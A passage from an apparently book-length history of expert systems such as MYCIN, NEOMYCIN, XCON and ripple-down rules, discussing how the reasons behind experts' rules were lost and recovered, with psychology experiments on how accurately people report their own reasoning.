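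Clancey found out how much this mattered when he tried to use the same rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It gave a student a case that MYCIN had already solved, and the student asked for facts and proposed diagnoses. GUIDON compared the student's questions and diagnoses with MYCIN's and commented on the differences.

For this purpose Clancey attached notes to the rules, including medical justifications. Under Rule 578, *Pseudomonas* may be the cause of bacterial meningitis if the patient has been seriously burned and no organisms are visible in the sample. According to its note, a burn is sterile at first, but other bacteria soon settle in it. By the third day, the group that includes *Pseudomonas* has taken over, and by the fifth it has invaded the tissue underneath. The note lists the physician Victor Yu as its author and cites a study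 of burned patients.

Rule 578 has no condition about time, so it applies equally to someone burned yesterday and someone burned last week, although the note implies that *Pseudomonas* is much more likely in the second patient. A student could infer this from the note, but MYCIN and GUIDON could not, because both programs handled it as a block of text.

One exchange with GUIDON persuaded Clancey that notes were not enough, and he calls it a pivotal example in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986). A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* was causing the infection and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although one of MYCIN's rules names *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not applied the rule because it had not yet established some of the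 rule's other conditions. The student had seen early signs of meningitis and gone straight to a possible cause, as a physician might.

GUIDON could not recognise a sensible answer because a rule's conditions all look alike. In the *Neisseria* rule, the patient's age is the evidence. Another rule concludes that a patient who is over 17 and an alcoholic may have a different infection. There the age condition only keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, and age alone would not lead anyone to suspect that infection. The physicians who wrote the rules knew which conditions mattered and which were there for convenience, but the rules did not include this distinction.

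Clancey's account of GUIDON shows what a tutor needed but could not get from the rules. It includes sample sessions but doesn't measure what students learned, so it can't show how much the missing reasons hindered them.

### Three missing layers

Clancey then went through MYCIN's rules to find out what their writers had left out. His main example was Rule 543, or the steroids rule, which concerns meningitis and corticosteroids and lists *E. coli* and two other bacteria as possible causes. In the 1983 article that also discusses the tetracycline rule, he sorts the missing knowledge into three layers.

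| Layer | What it explains | In the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Why a doctor would think of this now | She is looking for anything that widens the range of possible causes |
| Structure | What kinds of things the rule connects | Steroid use is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Support | Why the connection holds | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

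The structural layer shows that rules which look unrelated may share a reason. MYCIN had another rule that listed the same three bacteria for patients with very few white blood cells. A low count also means weak defences, so the two rules are instances of one idea. A doctor who understands that idea can apply it to a patient whose defences are weak from a third cause. MYCIN needed a separate rule for each cause, and it did not even contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

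MYCIN's rules left strategy implicit in the order of their conditions. The steroids rule lists meningitis before bacteria, and MYCIN checked conditions in order, so it always established meningitis first. The rule's author chose that order deliberately. But whether MYCIN asked about alcoholism or steroids first depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. Someone reading the program couldn't tell which orderings were deliberate.

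The strengths attached to the conclusions also obscured reasons, because they generally mixed how likely a disease was with how bad it would be to overlook it. If a new treatment made one of the infections less dangerous, its number should fall, but nobody could tell how much of a 0.4 was probability and how much was caution.

Support was the hardest layer to recover, because the physicians often could not justify their own rules. Some may never have learned a full causal account, and ordinary cases did not require one. If so, the reasons were missing before anyone wrote the rules. Clancey did not conclude that the physicians had known the reasons and left them out to save space. The observation that physicians often could not justify their rules comes from one project, with no count of how many physicians or rules were involved. Controlled experiments on elicitation are better evidence of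 how often this happens.

Questioning an expert did sometimes bring out the reason behind a rule. One of MYCIN's most forbidding rules is a table that converts five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid into strengths of evidence for and against four types of meningitis. An expert who was asked about it gave three answers, none of which is in the table. The first was a rule of thumb that a level below 40 suggests a virus and a level above 100 suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The second, more general, was that low protein suggests an acute illness and high protein a severe or long one. The third was that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein.

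MYCIN gave good advice on ordinary cases without any of the three layers, as Clancey acknowledges, but he gives a real example where such rules fail. The fungus *Coccidioides*, which can cause meningitis, lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, so a doctor who suspects it asks whether the patient has been there. One year, cases appeared around San Francisco among people who had not been to the valley, because freak winds had blown the fungus to them. A doctor could explain these cases by knowing that the valley mattered only because people breathe in the fungus there. MYCIN's rules did not include that reason, so they could not be used to explain the cases.

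The missing layers also made the program hard to maintain. Clancey reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that people who had not written the rules had difficulty modifying them. Even with the original authors' help, unraveling the rules took many hours of consultation.

### What NEOMYCIN recovered

That unravelling produced NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Reed Letsinger began in 1979. Their paper *NEOMYCIN* (1981) demonstrates the method on the rule about alcoholics. They moved the order of its conditions into an explicit tree of diseases, in which bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis and meningitis a kind of infection. They made the age check a separate fact about the world. A third condition expressed the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less, when there is laboratory evidence. MYCIN contained that principle only implicitly, in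 40 pairs of near-identical rules, whereas NEOMYCIN has separate rules for weighing evidence.

The strategy came largely from Tim Beckett, a physician with a reputation at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger taped his interviews and classes, in which he interrupted students with advice that contained almost no medicine. He told them to ask general questions before zeroing in, and warned against "leaving out the important things on top". Clancey and Letsinger turned such advice into rules that mention no disease. For example, when two diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature, such as how long the illness lasts, one rule has the program ask a question that separates them. By 1986, NEOMYCIN had 75 of these strategic rules.

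A strategy stated in general terms can be applied to cases its author never considered. MYCIN had a rule to consider one family of bacteria before another when the patient had a pelvic abscess. The principle behind the rule is to consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN contains that principle and a separate list of each disease's common causes, so adding a new disease only requires new entries in the list.

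In a sample case, the user tells NEOMYCIN that a four-year-old boy has double vision. The program classifies this as a neurological sign, adds meningitis as a possible diagnosis and prompts the user for how long the signs have lasted. The user enters 13 days, which makes chronic meningitis more likely and acute meningitis less likely. With MYCIN, the user had to think of meningitis first.

NEOMYCIN recovered much less of the support layer. In interviews, Clancey steered physicians towards strategy, partly to avoid "the bottomless pit of support explanations". Strategy and structure seemed limited enough to map completely, while each causal explanation leads to another. The program could therefore explain why it was asking about steroids at a given point, but it was no better than MYCIN at recognizing when a rule's purpose did not apply to a patient, which someone must be able to do to break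 the tetracycline rule safely.

There is also little evidence for the strategy. Clancey checked it against the reasoning of Beckett's best student, who did follow the procedure, and he describes this as proof that one such procedure exists. His group also built a program, ODYSSEUS, that used the strategy to infer a student's reasoning from the questions the student asked. In one printed example, a question about fever fits three different lines of reasoning, so the question alone does not show which one the student was following, just as the hospital manager's rejections alone did not show the reasons for them.

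### Asking for the reason along with the correction

In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Thomas Gruber tried to collect experts' strategies through corrections. His program, ASK, worked with a system for medical diagnosis. When the system proposed a next step, the physician could choose a different one, and ASK prompted her to justify her choice by pointing to features of the situation, such as the low cost of one test or the risk of another. ASK turned these features into a general rule for choosing between steps.

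This question is easier to answer than "Why is this rule true?" because the physician has just made a choice and only has to say how two options differ. But she could cite only features that the system had terms for. A robot that learns weights for a fixed list of features has the same limit. Gruber demonstrated ASK with a sample dialogue, which shows how a justification becomes a rule but not how often such rules lead to good choices for new patients.

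Disciple, a family of programs Gheorghe Tecuci and his colleagues have developed since the 1980s, collects reasons about the subject matter itself. The expert solves a problem step by step and explains each step, often by choosing from explanations the program builds from concepts it already has. From one explained example, Disciple forms a rule with two sets of conditions, a narrow set that stays close to the example and a broad set that covers everything the explanation might justify. For the steroids rule, the narrow set might cover patients on steroids and the broad set anyone with weak immune defences.

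Disciple then tries the rule on new problems. The expert accepts or rejects each result and explains what is wrong with any they reject, and the program uses the answers to bring the two sets of conditions closer together. This closely resembles a changed-case test, because the most useful new problems are those that the bold version of the rule covers and the cautious one doesn't.

In a 1999 trial, four US military experts with no background in knowledge engineering taught a version of Disciple to criticise battle plans. They needed only a few hours after their training, though they worked from an outline of the reasoning that the researchers had prepared. The trial shows that experts can teach in this way, but it didn't compare them with experts who corrected the system without explaining why, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

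Experts who teach Disciple also leave out details that seem too obvious to mention, as they would with a colleague. Its developers later added methods that analyse a rule's examples and prompt the expert for further explanations. Asking for reasons therefore did not remove the bottleneck, because the expert still had to know the reason and notice that the program lacked it, and the program needed concepts to express it.

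### Clancey's second thoughts

As a young researcher, Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In 1993, he thought the label should have read "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The group had pictured knowledge as something stored in experts' heads, which engineers moved into the machine and the machine passed on to students. He compared these engineers to priests who receive the word from above and hand it down as commandments. He wrote that the group had actually been building new models of medicine with the physicians.

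He also changed his view of justifications. In 1983 he had treated the support layer as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Ten years later he thought that people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule, depending on what they are using it for. He now wanted a *design rationale*, which records what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had been using it.

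By that standard, the comment on Rule 383 is better than it first appears. It identifies the failure that the rule was meant to repair, so a maintainer who later finds a better way to establish the category will know that the rule may no longer be needed. The medical note on burns doesn't help with that, but it is the only one of the two that helps a doctor with a patient who was burned yesterday. A maintainer and a doctor need different reasons for the same rule, which supports Clancey's point that a justification serves a purpose.

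The earlier diagnosis still stands after the revision, and Clancey himself wrote that the framework of strategy, structure and support "holds up". MYCIN's rules lacked information that people needed for unusual cases, whether or not a physician had ever known it. But the revision does weaken the obvious remedy, which is to ask the expert for the missing information. A physician who never learned why a rule works can't explain it, however skilful the interviewer. The reason may have to come from a textbook, or the physician and interviewer may have to work it out together.

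The older examples fit this view quite well. The expert on spinal-fluid protein gave the general account only when questioned, and the condition about the gut in Rule 383 came from TEIRESIAS; the expert only agreed to it. If people partly construct reasons as they explain, then it is worth checking both whether a reason matches the expert's original thinking and whether it leads to good decisions in new cases.

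Clancey had also come to see drawbacks in spelling everything out. NEOMYCIN contained the advice to ask general questions before specific ones. One could replace that advice with the reasons for it, for example that the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need data on how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop asking general questions first in situations where doing so was still good but nobody had listed the reason.

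He wrote that if he had held these views in 1975, he would have started by taking MYCIN itself into the medical school. He would have shown students cases it handled well, then challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

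## Expert systems outside their original domain

By then the computer scientist John McCarthy had already devised a case that MYCIN handled badly. He reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that if a user enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

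McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually don't recognise their own limits. *Brittleness* is a sharp loss of competence just outside the cases a system was built for. MYCIN's builders designed it for meningitis and blood infections, and on those it did as well as specialists and better than practising physicians. Cholera, an infection of the gut, was outside its scope.

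### Knowledge nobody thought to mention

MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but included no concept of illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that the rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting its effects. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered those effects. A user could not ask MYCIN what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home.

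Asking the experts for the apparently missing reason probably wouldn't have helped. A physician asked to justify the advice would have said that tetracycline kills the bacterium, which is true and still holds for this patient. The program lacked the fact that a drug only helps people who live long enough to benefit from it, which is so ordinary that nobody explains it to a colleague.

McCarthy also doubted that if-then rules could represent knowledge of this kind. He gave the example that objects often make a noise when they collide. People use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, and to predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel, whereas a rule ties the fact to a single use. Someone could have corrected MYCIN by adding a rule about replacing fluids in cholera, but would then have needed another rule for the next disease that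 kills quickly.

MYCIN failed more safely on bacteria it had no entry for than on cholera, where it gave its advice without any warning. Doctors came to understand *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease, only after the program was finished. When a user typed in a new bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere.

McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some thought so, if somebody kept it up to date. Others thought it was far from usable because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy judged that it did reasonably well as long as the user had common sense, since a physician would know to treat the patient's diarrhoea too. An agent that writes and sends prescriptions by itself has no physician to catch such omissions.

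Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common knowledge for computers, often told stories about expert systems failing. A program for diagnosing skin diseases concluded that a rusty car had measles because of its reddish-brown spots. Another program approved a car loan for a teenager who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. These are anecdotes, and the first is a prank, but they show a limit of learning from corrections. A dermatologist could correct the skin program every day for ten years without ever giving "because it is a car" as a reason, since all the clinic's patients would be people.

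### A program that changed hospitals

In the early 1970s the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It applied Bayes' rule to counts of how often each symptom had occurred with each disease in past patients, instead of using rules from experts. In a 1972 trial with 304 patients, its diagnosis was right 91.8% of the time, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case.

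The program did less well with patients in Copenhagen because its figures described patients in Leeds. It contained no experts' rules, so the drop can't have come from losing the reasons behind them. Suppose that a certain kind of tenderness is three times as common in appendicitis as in pain that clears up by itself. Where the two conditions are equally common, a patient with that tenderness has a 75% chance of appendicitis. Where the harmless pain is four times as common as appendicitis, the chance is 43%. Doctors in another city may also press harder or use the word "tender" more freely, which would make the factor of three wrong as well.

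The remedy is to agree on what the terms mean and count the cases again. A surgeon who moves to a new hospital has the same problem, because she can't work out how many of her new patients have an inflamed appendix from knowing why it hurts.

A later trial covered eight British centres and 16,737 patients. Doctors' first diagnoses were right 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% of the time while they were using it. The second figure measures doctors working with the program's help, so it can't be compared directly with the 91.8%. But the improvement shows that a program can be useful outside the place where it was developed.

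### Keeping XCON up to date

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, let customers choose the parts for their machines from hundreds of components. Many orders left out a necessary part or combined parts that didn't work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program, R1, to complete each order and work out where each part went in the cabinets. Digital renamed it XCON and used it every day for years, something the Stanford group never achieved with MYCIN. XCON is therefore a good case for studying how long-term correction affects a set of rules.

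The first version had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that this was half of what it needed. In *The Formative Years*, he describes showing its output to Digital's experts. Whenever an expert found a mistake, the two talked until they could say in which situations the program's action was wrong and what it should do instead. McDermott usually came away with several new rules, one for the mistake and others for related situations it had brought to the expert's mind. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, because special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

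These conversations made clear which cases each correction applied to, and they worked. Six experts checked the program's next 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

The number of rules in XCON kept growing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed well enough, but people found it increasingly hard to change, and Digital designed a new rule language for its successor.

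*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives a breakdown of 2,500 rules that Digital had by then added to the original program.

| Purpose of the added rules | Share |
|---|---|
| Major refinements of what the program already covered | Just under 40% |
| Minor refinements to improve the output | 10% |
| New types of computer | About 35% |
| New tasks, such as laying out cables | About 15% |

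About half of the new rules came from new products and new duties. An expert in 1979 couldn't have explained the details of a computer that Digital hadn't yet started selling. The refinements are harder to interpret, because the breakdown doesn't show whether better reasons would have made any of them unnecessary.

The Digital group that took over maintenance of XCON had trouble with it from the start. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the group needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could manage on its own, even though the program had only about 1,000 rules at the time. Most of the group were engineers with no training in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott had used.

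The design also made it hard for a newcomer to tell from reading a rule what it would do. McDermott had grouped the rules by stage of the job, so that each could rely on what earlier stages had done. This kept the rules short but left their assumptions unstated. When several rules fitted a situation, the program generally chose the most specific, so a new rule could stop an old, unchanged one from ever applying. Digital eventually found the product knowledge too complex for any one person and divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

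*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar program at the telephone company AT&T. Most of its rules about which parts could go together followed from the physical structure of the equipment. Others existed because the marketing department wanted them, or because they made a product easier to order or cheaper to build. Leaving out the reasons might have caused mistakes, because marketing rules and physical rules would then look the same. A maintainer can drop a marketing rule when the marketing changes, but dropping a physical one produces equipment that can't be assembled.

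XCON was nevertheless a success. It configured more than 97% of the orders for its main family of computers, and Bobrow and colleagues considered its upkeep expensive but well worth the money.

### Corrections stored as exceptions

Some builders of expert systems concluded from experiences like these that deeper reasons were not worth pursuing. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff argues that veterans make nearly all their decisions by rules of thumb, and that even in unfamiliar situations they use broader ones instead of causal theory. His company helped customers record such rules, run the program, and ask the expert for more rules whenever the program made a mistake. He found that an unexpected error could prompt an expert to immediately state a rule involving factors nobody had mentioned before. He drew on experience with about 2,000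 sets of rules, but his company sold the tools, and he concedes that the evidence of success is mainly anecdotal.

A group in Sydney developed the same idea into an exact method. Its members had maintained GARVAN-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute that added clinical comments to laboratory reports for family doctors. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, lists it among the first four medical expert systems in routine use. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen proposed *ripple-down rules* in 1988 because they were frustrated by the maintenance work. An expert who disagrees with a conclusion leaves the old rule unchanged and adds an exception beneath it. The program stores the exception with the case that prompted it.

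Richards uses a small example about animals.

1. An expert sees a frog and enters Rule 1: if it croaks, it is a frog. The program keeps this frog on file as the rule's "cornerstone case".
2. Another animal arrives that croaks and has black spots and short back legs. Rule 1 applies, so the program concludes that it is a frog.
3. The expert rejects this and enters "toad".
4. The program compares the new animal with the frog on file, and the expert chooses a feature that distinguishes them. Spots or short legs will do. Breeding in water won't, because the frog does that too.
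5. Suppose she chooses short legs. The program files the new rule as an exception to Rule 1, with the toad as its cornerstone case. From then on it classifies croaking animals with short back legs as toads and other croaking animals as frogs.

The expert doesn't have to know how the rest of the rules work, because her exception can only affect cases that already reach Rule 1. The original frog is still classified as a frog. In XCON, by contrast, a maintainer had to work out which other rules a change might affect.

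The group's first system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on pathology reports from about 1990. It grew to roughly 2,000 rules. A pathologist added most of them while the system was in use, taking a few minutes for each. Fourteen laboratories had used a commercial successor, Labwizard, to build about 100 sets of rules and process some 30 million patient reports by 2009. Richards reports that each Labwizard rule took about one minute of the expert's time on average, even in systems with thousands of rules. At that rate, 3,000 rules would take 50 hours. XCON took more than 50 person-years, but that figure includes programming as well as rule-writing, and XCON's task was harder.

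These figures come mostly from people who worked on the method, but laboratories kept adding rules even after the supplier began charging for each use, so they presumably found it worthwhile. The figures are good evidence that experts can correct a large system for years without giving deep reasons.

Pathology suits the method unusually well because each case arrives as a list of measurements, and a pathologist can check the program's comment before it goes out. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, remark that medical expert systems seem to have had most of their success in interpreting laboratory data. Someone still has to decide at the start which features the system will record, and an expert can't cite a difference in a feature that was left out.

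### A difference in place of a reason

An exception gives more information than a rejection because the expert has to say how the new case differs from an old one. This rules out any explanation that fits both cases equally well, but several may remain. If the expert had chosen black spots instead of short legs to identify the toad, the system would still have classified it correctly, but it would have misclassified the next spotted frog as a toad. The expert would then have had to add an exception to the exception. Richards cites studies in which experts usually needed two or three rules to get a conclusion right.

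Suppose a clinic used ripple-down rules for the tetracycline advice. The first rule withholds these drugs from children under 8, and its cornerstone case is a six-year-old with a minor infection. A six-year-old with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever arrives, and the doctor overrules the program. She picks the suspected disease as the difference between the two cases and enters an exception. The program will then handle every such child correctly. But if the next child has another infection that only a tetracycline would cure, the program will withhold the drug, and the doctor must catch that mistake too.

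A colleague who had heard the reason could have decided the second case without help. A system built on ripple-down rules lacks that reason, so the clinic has to correct it one case at a time. In a laboratory where an expert reviews the reports, each correction takes about a minute. The consequences of the missing reason are much more serious where nobody checks the output or where a single mistake can kill.

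Compton's group tried to reduce this problem by having the program warn its users. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes the aim as a system that asks for help when a case is beyond its competence. Richards describes a version in which the program kept a profile of the values permitted for each conclusion and alerted the pathologist when a new case fell outside it. The developers still had to add common knowledge one piece at a time, as filters to stop pointless checks such as the ovulatory status of a male patient.

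### Why the justification changes with the case

Compton and Jansen's theory of why their method worked was that experts never explain how they reached a conclusion. In their view, experts instead justify the conclusion as correct, and make up the justification to fit the situation in which they are asked for it. Pathologists at the Garvan Institute would look at a report and give their conclusion, and would point to features that supported it only if someone pressed them.

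An expert who has to explain why an animal is a toad and not a frog might point to its legs. If the alternative were a lizard, she would point to its croaking. Both answers are good, but neither describes how she recognised the toad, which she may have done at a glance. An engineer who writes either answer as a general rule will soon find exceptions to it. Ripple-down rules avoid this problem by storing each answer with the comparison that prompted it.

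This is close to Clancey's later view of MYCIN. It also implies that a set of rules may never be complete, because new cases keep producing new comparisons. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites one of Compton's projects that always needed one more important change, and notes that this can happen even when the subject does not change. Some of XCON's constant revision may have had the same cause.

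This evidence doesn't justify the word "never". Compton and Jansen drew on their experience with GARVAN-ES1, and a method that doesn't need experts to report their reasoning can't show that they are unable to. A doctor who works through an unusual case step by step may well remember some of the steps. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* discusses the wider view that people form much of their knowledge while dealing with the problem in front of them. It notes that tools such as ripple-down rules still needed an experiment to show how well they account for this.

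The practical argument holds even if the psychological claim is too strong. The feature an expert picks has to separate two cases correctly, which the program can check against the cases on file, but it doesn't have to be what produced her judgment. An expert with poor access to her own reasons can therefore still give useful corrections, though neither she nor the program can tell from those cases how widely the feature will work beyond them.

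### What else was missing

Nobody counted how often expert systems failed because they lacked the reason behind a decision, and the best-known failures are famous partly because they are funny. Individual cases can still be sorted by what would have prevented them.

| Failure | What would have prevented it | Would an expert's explanation of the rule have included it? |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN withholds tetracycline from a child who will die without it | Knowing that the rule protects teeth | Yes, if the expert knew |
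| MYCIN misses a fungal infection that the wind carried out of its usual valley | Knowing that people breathe the fungus in | Probably |
| MYCIN treats cholera with an antibiotic alone | Knowing that the patient may die of fluid loss first | Probably not, because it is too obvious |
| The skin program diagnoses a car | Knowing that cars don't catch diseases | No |
| The Leeds program does less well in Copenhagen | Local counts and shared definitions | No |
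| XCON can't configure a new model | The new model's specifications | No |

Missing reasons clearly explain the first two failures but not the last two, in which the world had changed or the program had moved to a different part of it. Reasons still help a little in those cases, by showing a maintainer which rules the change affects. XCON's figures suggest that handling such changes can make up about half of the work in a business that keeps introducing products. The share was presumably lower in a field like meningitis.

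The failures in between are harder to classify, because a reason is useful only to someone with the relevant common knowledge. "People breathe the fungus in" explains the cases around San Francisco only to someone who knows that wind carries dust and that people can inhale dust from a valley without visiting it. If MYCIN's builders had added the sentence about breathing, they would have needed to add those facts too. An expert can leave them out when speaking to another doctor, and perhaps to a language model that has learned them from text.

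## Experiments that compare asking experts with watching them

Clancey met physicians who could not justify their own rules, and Compton came to believe that experts make up justifications to fit the occasion. Both were generalising from programs they had worked on. To measure how often people are wrong about their own reasons, an experimenter has to know the real reason without asking them, and usually does so by building that reason into the experiment.

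### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no. The psychologists found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of clothes.

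In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless, and all of those people credited that hint.

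Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by remembering what did. Their best evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment guessed the same influences that the participants reported, including the wrong ones. On this view, a stated reason will be right only when the true cause is noticeable and plausible.

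That limits what an agent can learn by asking for reasons. If a paediatrician's answer is only what any paediatrician would find plausible, a language model could probably have guessed it. Asking would still help with a local reason, such as Norvale's late deliveries. It would help least with influences that seem too silly to matter, such as whether a draft was the last one in the pile.

The stocking study is weaker evidence about specialists than about shoppers, because nobody could have had a good reason for choosing among four identical pairs, whereas a specialist usually has a good reason for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that in several of their studies the planted cause may have mattered less than the causes people named. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although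 their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics later reanalysed one of the experiments, in which people judged a job applicant, and found evidence that the participants had some awareness of what had influenced them.

Almost thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cited the article but no research programme was continuing the work. In their own experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Many people then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

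### Thinking aloud during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the answer depends on when and how someone asks. In their model, people can report whatever they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at one moment. People who think aloud while working only have to voice those contents, but explaining a decision may require information that was never in mind. They then infer it, which is how they come to give wrong reasons.

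By this account, many of Nisbett and Wilson's participants had little chance of reporting their reasons accurately. The questions often came too late. Some asked about things people could not have remembered, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. Others gave so much background that people could answer without remembering anything. These objections mostly don't apply to the stocking survey, because the interviewers asked people as soon as they had chosen. But if nobody had paid attention to position, Ericsson and Simon would also expect nobody to report it. The two sides disagree less about the data than about how often people are aware of the real reason when they decide.

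When people do report as they go, their words and actions can agree very closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But that task was new and simple, and practice makes reports less complete. In another experiment they review, people memorised pairs of words with the help of linking words from earlier lists. Those who practised for ten more rounds after mastering the list were less likely to report any linking words. Surgeons have practised for years, so their reports may also be less complete.

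A third experiment offers a way to measure what an explanation leaves out. People learned to sort items by a hidden rule and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later they sorted the items again from their notes, and so did strangers who had never seen the task. All the sortings were fairly similar, but the writers' second attempt agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempt. The writers had evidently known something during the experiment that they didn't write down. Any expert's explanation could be tested the same way, by giving it to a stranger and checking whether the stranger makes the same decisions as the expert.

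Later studies mostly support Ericsson and Simon on timing. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while making a decision revealed more of the intermediate steps than people who spoke afterwards. In a test of four tasks, however, thinking aloud generally slowed people down and changed their accuracy in two of them, simple addition and choosing between gambles. But reports that people gave afterwards contained a good deal of forgetting or invention in all four.

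Most corrections of an AI agent come after the event, if only by a few seconds. To learn the reason for a correction, the agent would therefore do best to ask immediately what the person noticed in that case. Asking the manager "What caught your eye in this order?" draws on something that was recently in her mind, whereas asking "Why do you generally reject orders from Norvale?" invites her to construct a theory.

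### What each method draws out

Builders of expert systems had little evidence to help them choose among the many ways of questioning specialists. According to *First generation expert systems* (1988), they tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solved problems, and no single method was best everywhere.

A group at Nottingham University ran some of the few controlled comparisons. It tested four methods:

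- In a structured interview, the expert answers prepared questions.
- In protocol analysis, she thinks aloud while working through cases, and an engineer analyses the transcript.
- In a card sort, she sorts cards bearing the names of objects into piles, and says what distinguishes the piles.
- In laddering, which Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, in *Laddering*, describe as a form of structured questioning, the interviewer moves up and down from one concept to more general and more specific ones until they form a hierarchy.

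Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues gave each participant an interview or a think-aloud session, followed by a card sort or laddering. They used this design with 32 geology students who identified igneous rocks and 32 geography students who identified glacial features. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990) used experts, eight in flint tools and eight in pottery. The researchers turned everything participants said into if-then rules, counted the clauses, and divided the count by the minutes that the session and transcription had taken.

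Thinking aloud was the least efficient method. Card sorts and laddering did well and often brought out things that the other two methods missed. This doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, because clauses per minute measure how much people say, not whether it guided their decisions. Transcribing free speech also takes much longer than recording how people sorted cards. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, note that thinking aloud, though inefficient, yielded knowledge that was hard to get in other ways.

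The student experiments had an advantage over those with real experts, because the students' teachers could list everything there was to know. Each geology student's sessions covered only about 30% of that list, although the 32 students together covered it well. Yet the students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud, so they must have been using knowledge they didn't voice. The experiment can't show whether they were unable to voice it or had no occasion to.

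Burton and colleagues also questioned people who knew nothing about a subject, who still produced plausible sets of rules using only common sense. Their answers, like the guesses outsiders made about participants' reasons in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, show that people can give a sensible explanation without having access to the reasoning behind a decision. An engineer who can't tell a novice's rules from an expert's by reading them has to test the rules on cases.

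These experiments have limits. Groups of eight experts are small, and at least one result did not hold up. Burton and colleagues found that showing people the rules from their last session affected how much they produced in the next, but an experiment with three times as many people found no such effect. Most of the tasks also involved identification or diagnosis. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues worked with specialists in factory lighting to try a method closer to observation. The expert asks for facts about a case, as in the game of twenty questions, and the engineer infers rules from what she asks for. Clancey's group used students' questions in much the same way.

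Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open the airway through the neck, and compared their lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons left out about half of the actions and almost three-quarters of the decisions. In interviews about the same operation, they described fewer than half of the steps unprompted and about two-thirds under detailed questioning, so they were able to describe some of the missing steps but hadn't done so until asked. The omitted decisions matter most to a learner, who can see on film where a surgeon makes an incision but not why the surgeon chose that place.

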